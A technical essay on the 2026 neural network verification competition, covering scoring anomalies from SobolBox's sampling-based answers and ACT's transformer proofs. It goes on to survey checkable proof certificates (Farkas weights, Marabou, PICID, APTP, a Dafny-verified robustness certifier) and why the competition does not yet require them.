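ACT and SobolBox also each lost a place because of penalties. Without its ten penalties, ACT would have scored about 765 and finished ninth, ahead of SuperSimple. Without its two, SobolBox would have scored about 546 and finished eleventh, ahead of nnenum. α,β-CROWN won despite its error. CORA lost 15 points on SAT ReLU but would have finished sixth anyway, and nnenum lost about 128 points over four benchmarks but would still have finished eleventh without the penalties.

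### Credit for proofs that SobolBox calls unsound

SobolBox received credit for 204 "unsat" answers in 2026, although its developer describes such answers as unsound. The rules allow this because points depend only on the answer, so an "unsat" reached by sampling or guessing earns the same 10 points as one reached by a valid proof.

SobolBox scored 451 points, but would have scored only about 277 if it had answered "unknown" instead of "unsat" wherever it found no counterexample. It would have gained 50 points on cGAN, where its two penalties wiped out its score, but lost far more on ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench. Even if both penalties were for false proofs, its rivals caught only 2 of its 206 "unsat" answers, or about 1 percent, well below the break-even rate of 6.25 percent.

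Nearly all of SobolBox's 204 answers were probably right, since at least 203 of them agree with an accepted result from α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN, TLL Verify Bench and the aircraft-maintenance set, which account for 195 of the 204 answers. On cGAN, the two tools' accepted "unsat" answers overlap on at least eight instances.

This agreement is weak evidence of how SobolBox would do on harder instances. Most of its credits came from networks with two to five inputs, where a few thousand samples cover the region fairly well. It had far more incorrect results in 2025 than in 2026, when it was more cautious and gave no accepted "unsat" answers on safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs. A user who sees only the totals can't tell which of a tool's proofs rest on samples. The organisers could fix this by asking each team to declare whether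 its tool's "unsat" answers are meant as proofs, and by awarding points for "unsat" only to teams that say yes.

### ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs

In 2026 ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances. α,β-CROWN came next with 123. No tool found a counterexample to any instance, and Ladner and colleagues neither confirm nor question ACT's result.

The result is surprising because it repeats Marabou's perfect score on the same set, and because ACT was much weaker on some other image benchmarks. ACT proved 35 instances on CIFAR-100 and 2 on the CORA benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 25. ACT's entry describes no technique designed for transformers.

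None of this is evidence of an error. A tool's performance can vary greatly with the type of network, and ACT did well on ReluSplitter. It proved 90 instances there, more than any other tool except α,β-CROWN and vibecheck. If α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are correct, at most 77 of ACT's can be false, and all 200 properties may well hold.

The claim affects everyone else's score in any case. A tool's score on a benchmark is its share of the best total, so ACT's 2,000 points became the new yardstick:

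| Tool | Accepted proofs | Score in 2026 | Score if ACT had not taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100.0 | none |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 | 90.2 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 | 56.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 | 51.2 |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

Rivals that had proved more instances lost more points. α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points, more than twice what it lost from its own penalty on SoundnessBench. The rankings did not change in 2026, but only 88 points separated third and fourth place, so a similar claim on two or three benchmarks could change the ranking in a closer contest.

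Five counterexamples would have put ACT behind α,β-CROWN on this benchmark, since each one turns a gain of 10 points into a loss of 150. Even if they exist, they would be hard to find by attack, because a strong attack has already failed on every image in the set. A more promising test would be to run the submitted version of ACT on the small transformers with planted counterexamples that revealed soundness errors in Marabou. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench in 2026, and the competition's version of SoundnessBench contains no transformers.

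## Proofs that another program can check

ACT's 200 vision-transformer results are hard to judge because ACT returned only "unsat" for each one. A verifier can also output a proof that a second program can check without searching for counterexamples. The checker can be far simpler than the verifier. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) puts α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at about 20,000 lines of code each and its own checker at 800. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving a whole verifier correct is usually intractable, but that only the checker has to be correct if every answer comes with a proof.

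### A contradiction at every leaf

Suppose the toy network has the constant 2.5, so that h = 2.5 − r₁ − r₂, with r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs between −1 and 1. The property holds because r₁ + r₂ never exceeds 2. Linear bounds on the whole square only give h ≥ −0.5, however, so the verifier has to split on the ReLUs. It ends up with three cases:

1. r₁ is inactive.
2. r₁ is active and r₂ is inactive.
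3. Both are active.

The splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases. A proof consists of this tree and, for each leaf, a certificate that no counterexample exists in that case.

In case 3, r₁ + r₂ equals 2x₁, so a counterexample would have to satisfy two inequalities:

- 2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 0 (the property fails)
- x₁ − 1 ≤ 0 (the input is in the region)

Adding the first to twice the second gives

(2.5 − 2x₁) + 2(x₁ − 1) ≤ 0, or 0.5 ≤ 0.

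This is false, so the two inequalities can't both hold. The certificate is just the pair of weights, 1 and 2. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these weights, adds the results, and confirms that x₁ cancels and the remaining statement is false. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the weights.

Case 2 works the same way with three inequalities, 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − 1 ≤ 0 and x₂ − 1 ≤ 0, each with weight 1. Case 1 also needs a lemma about the other ReLU, r₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 shows that the input of r₂ is at most 2, so its output is also at most 2. A counterexample would need r₂ ≥ 2.5, which contradicts this bound. The checker confirms the addition and then looks up the ReLU step in a short list of permitted rules.

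Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that non-negative weights of this kind exist exactly when the inequalities can't all hold at once. A leaf that contains a counterexample therefore has no valid certificate. If the constant is 1.5, the same weights give −0.5 ≤ 0, which is true and therefore not a contradiction. No other weights would work either, because the counterexample (1, 0.1) satisfies both inequalities. The verifier that mixed up its interval ends could still print "unsat" for this network, but it couldn't produce weights that a correct checker would accept.

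The checker checks that every split in the proof tree has both branches. If the verifier had dropped case 3, the tree would be missing a leaf and the checker would reject the proof.

Checking one certificate takes little time. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Because the checker can calculate with exact fractions, its result doesn't depend on the tolerances of the solver that found the weights.

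### Marabou's proofs, from 2022 onwards

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* introduced this method for Marabou in 2022. Marabou describes the network by linear equations and gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. Its certificates contain one weight per equation, and the checker works out the rest from the limits. In case 3, the weighted equations combine into 2x₁ − s = 0, where s = r₁ + r₂. Since x₁ is at most 1 and s would have to be at least 2.5, the left side is at most −0.5 and can't be zero.

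The 2022 paper proposed trusting the checker, as is common for such programs. But the checker was written in C++ as part of Marabou, and its own rounding or bugs could let a bad proof through. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. This allowed them to prove that the checker accepts only correct proofs. However, the developers of a newer tool, PICID, say that the Imandra checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

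Proof size is also a problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) traces which facts a contradiction depends on and deletes the others. Its best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and checking 30 to 88 percent faster, while adding 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the same analysis to speed up the search. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for true-or-false formulas. If a leaf lies under ten assumptions about ReLUs but its contradiction uses only three, no counterexample can satisfy those three together. PICID can then skip every other case that combines them, and the time saved offsets part of the work spent on proofs.

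PICID also writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so people who didn't work on the verifier can supply the checker. In tests on four sets of competition benchmarks, with networks of up to 1,024 neurons, an existing checker, Carcara, accepted over 99.9 percent of the proofs. PICID gave one unsound answer, and the proof narrowed down the steps where the error could have started. Checking the proof would have been enough to notice the error, without the sampled ranges, attacks or rival verifiers described earlier.

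Rounding errors can make a certificate invalid even when the verdict is right, so Marabou tests each certificate before writing it. If one fails, Marabou marks that step in the proof as a "hole" for a more exact solver to fill in. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work that found such failures to be rare. It is still worth counting the holes, because a proof that has any depends on the solver that fills them.

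### Leaving the certificates to the checker

Duong and colleagues made proofs much shorter by leaving out the weights. Their format, APTP, lists only which ReLUs are active or inactive at each leaf. For the toy network, this part of the proof would have three lines:

- N_1 < 0
- N_1 ≥ 0 and N_2 < 0
- N_1 ≥ 0 and N_2 ≥ 0

The checker first confirms that the lines form a complete tree. It then reads the network from the ONNX file, adds the assumptions of one leaf at a time and uses Gurobi to check whether any solution exists. If Gurobi finds no solution for any leaf, the checker certifies the proof.

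This design suits verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT because they don't have to produce Farkas weights. They only have to record their splits, and Duong and colleagues adapted both tools to do so. The checker has to do more work in return, since any ReLU that the verifier didn't split on may still be undecided. The two verifiers divide the work differently:

| | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
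| Leaves per proof, mean (median) | 230 (180) | 95 (36) |
| Undecided ReLUs in the checker's problems, mean (median) | 414 (179) | 601 (545) |

α,β-CROWN gives the checker more problems, but they tend to be easier. Duong and colleagues suggest that a developer could verify quickly while the network is still changing and switch to settings that give easily checked proofs once all the properties hold.

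The method was tested on 400 true properties of 16 networks, the largest with 3,920 neurons. Verification, proof generation and checking together had to finish within 1,000 seconds.

| Networks | Properties | NeuralSAT with the new checker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 200 | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional | 200 | 177 | 1 |

The totals of 363 and 70 cover the whole process, so part of the gap comes from Marabou being a slower verifier, not from its checker. A fairer measure of the new checker is the share of the proofs it received that it could confirm. This was between 93.7 and 99.4 percent for two configurations each of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

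The checker's main weakness is that it relies on Gurobi, which both verifiers also use for some of their work. It encodes the network for Gurobi in much the same way as MIPVerify, the verifier that Zombori and colleagues caused to give wrong answers by using very large weights. A network with such weights might therefore produce errors in both the verifier and the checker. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers as a safeguard, but exact arithmetic on Farkas certificates would be safer still. They also tested the checker's core with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, but only to a limited depth.

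### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to shorten a proof is to shrink the network first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part proof. One part shows that the property holds for a smaller, abstract network. The other shows that the abstract network's possible outputs include every output of the original, so a proof for the smaller network also covers the larger one.

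Their design uses CORA to merge neurons with similar ranges. Suppose CORA removes a neuron whose output lies between 0.09 and 0.11 and whose weight in the next layer is −5. The neuron contributed between −0.55 and −0.45 to that layer, so CORA adds this interval to the layer's constant term. The checker only has to confirm that the interval is wide enough. Marabou can then treat the interval as a pair of inequalities and produce its usual proof.

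The procedure generates a proof only after a verifier returns "unsat" on the abstract network. If the verifier finds a counterexample that isn't one for the original network, the procedure restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect shorter proofs because the abstract network has fewer neurons, but their paper presents a design without an implementation or measurements. Coarse merging could widen the intervals so much that the verifier needs more splits, which would cancel some of the saving.

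### A certifier whose own code is proved correct

Developers can also prove a program correct once, instead of checking a proof of each answer. This is practical only if the program is simple. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, note that proving code correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They chose the Lipschitz check described earlier, which certifies an input if the predicted class scores more than L·ε above every other class, and wrote it in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier.

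In the process they found three ways to fool an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues:

- **Small weights.** To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it. When the true length was even smaller, this made L far too low.
- **Tied scores.** The code was supposed to leave the winning class out of the comparison, but it left out every class with the same score as the winner. If all classes tied, it had nothing to compare and certified the input for any ε.
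- **Rounding.** For extremely small weights, L came out as 0, so the code certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first flaw by taking an ordinary MNIST classifier and repeatedly halving the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes what the network computes. The certifier reported that 98.42 percent of the test images were both correctly classified and robust within a straight-line distance of ε = 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

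Even without bugs, the earlier design could have issued false certificates, because it underestimated how much each layer can stretch a vector. It used the power method, which approaches the true maximum from below. For example, a layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged has a maximum stretch of 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the power method estimates 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the maximum from above and gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 for the same layer. Because these estimates are never too low, the iteration can stop at any point and still give a valid bound.

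Correctness cost them very little on ordinary networks trained for this kind of certificate:

| Network | Time to compute the bounds | Inputs certified by the proved code | Inputs certified by the earlier code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% |
| Fashion MNIST | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% |

After that, each input takes about 8 milliseconds. The close agreement suggests that the old code's errors matter mostly when somebody exploits them, as with the rounding attacks on other verifiers.

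The proved certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add in each layer). This is a serious restriction for images. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified only 57.7 percent of test images, about 30 percentage points below the best networks trained for this kind of robustness. The proof also treats the network as a function on real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding errors, which Murray's later work addresses.

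### What the user still has to trust

A valid certificate can prove something about the wrong network. In the pooling example, the property was that y₁ + y₂ stays below 1.8, and the faulty code counted the middle input x₂ only once. A counterexample to the faulty version would have to satisfy

1.8 − x₁/2 − x₂/2 − x₃/2 ≤ 0.

Adding half of each input limit gives 0.3 ≤ 0, a contradiction. If the checker takes the inequality from the verifier, it will accept the false proof. If it builds the inequality from the ONNX file with its own correct code, x₂ has a coefficient of 1, the same weights no longer cancel it, and the checker rejects the proof. No other weights would give a valid proof, because (1, 1, 1) is a real counterexample. A checker therefore has to read both the network and the property file independently. Confusing "and" with "or" in the property file can result in a valid proof of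 the wrong property.

The proof also has to start early enough. PICID simplifies each instance before it starts recording a proof, and it settled some instances during this step without producing one. An error in the simplification would be as hard to notice as one in a verifier that produces no proofs.

*TorchLean* (2026) aims to reduce differences between a network and the version of it used in a proof. It defines networks inside Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and uses the same definition to check bounds and certificates from outside verifiers. Developers can then make the outside verifier as fast and complicated as they like. Someone still has to check that the Lean definition matches the network in use.

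Even a formally proved program depends on assumptions. Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny several facts of linear algebra as axioms. These are textbook results and unlikely to be wrong, but a mistake in writing one down could undermine the proof. The user also has to trust Dafny, Lean or Imandra. Exact arithmetic in the checker removes only the checker's rounding errors, so the deployed network can still differ from the one in the proof.

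### Why VNN-COMP does not require proofs yet

Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "unsat" results as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, to follow as research on generating such proofs grows. None of the thirteen tool descriptions in the 2026 report mentions proof output, so requiring proofs immediately would probably have left most entrants without points for "unsat" results.

The leading tools use bound propagation on GPUs, which isn't incompatible with Farkas certificates. With the constant 3.5, the linear bounds from the first section prove the toy property without any splits. They amount to adding four inequalities:

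- 3.5 − r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0
- r₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 ≤ 0
- r₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 ≤ 0
- x₁ − 1 ≤ 0

Everything else cancels, leaving 0.5 ≤ 0. So when a bound-propagation tool closes a case, it has already done the arithmetic for a certificate, but it normally discards the intermediate numbers.

Storing them would take a lot of memory. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once, as Li and colleagues describe. For a network with 10,000 ReLUs, storing one 32-bit weight per ReLU takes 40 kilobytes per sub-box, or 800 megabytes for a batch of 20,000. The two middle inequalities also depend on each ReLU's input lying between −2 and 2, so the proof must also justify those ranges, or the checker must recompute them. Elboher and colleagues note that proof production already uses a lot of memory and forces verifiers to switch off some optimisations.

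GPU rounding is a smaller obstacle. Weights calculated in 32 bits may not cancel exactly, leaving a term such as 0.0000001·x₁. Since x₁ lies between −1 and 1, that term changes the sum by at most 0.0000001, so an exact checker can allow for it and still reach a contradiction from 0.5. It would reject a proof only if the margin were about as small as the leftover terms.

APTP avoids most of the storage, but it only handles splits on ReLUs and similar units, and many tools split the input region instead when the network is small. It also doesn't cover the transformers, sigmoid units and trigonometric functions in some competition benchmarks. Size is another limit, since the largest network in Duong and colleagues' tests had 1.7 million parameters, while VGGNet16, an image classifier in the competition, has 138 million. The organisers would also have to pay for the checking.

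They could start with optional proofs on small ReLU benchmarks. PICID's tests included ACAS Xu, Cersyve and safeNLP, all in the regular track in 2026. SobolBox, which only samples, could not earn points for a proof there.

SAT ReLU would be another good candidate. By Farkas' lemma, SuperSimple's linear bounds could not have produced a valid certificate for any of its 31 accepted "unsat" answers on that benchmark, so a checker would have rejected them all. ACT's transformer results could not be checked this way until a proof format covers transformers.
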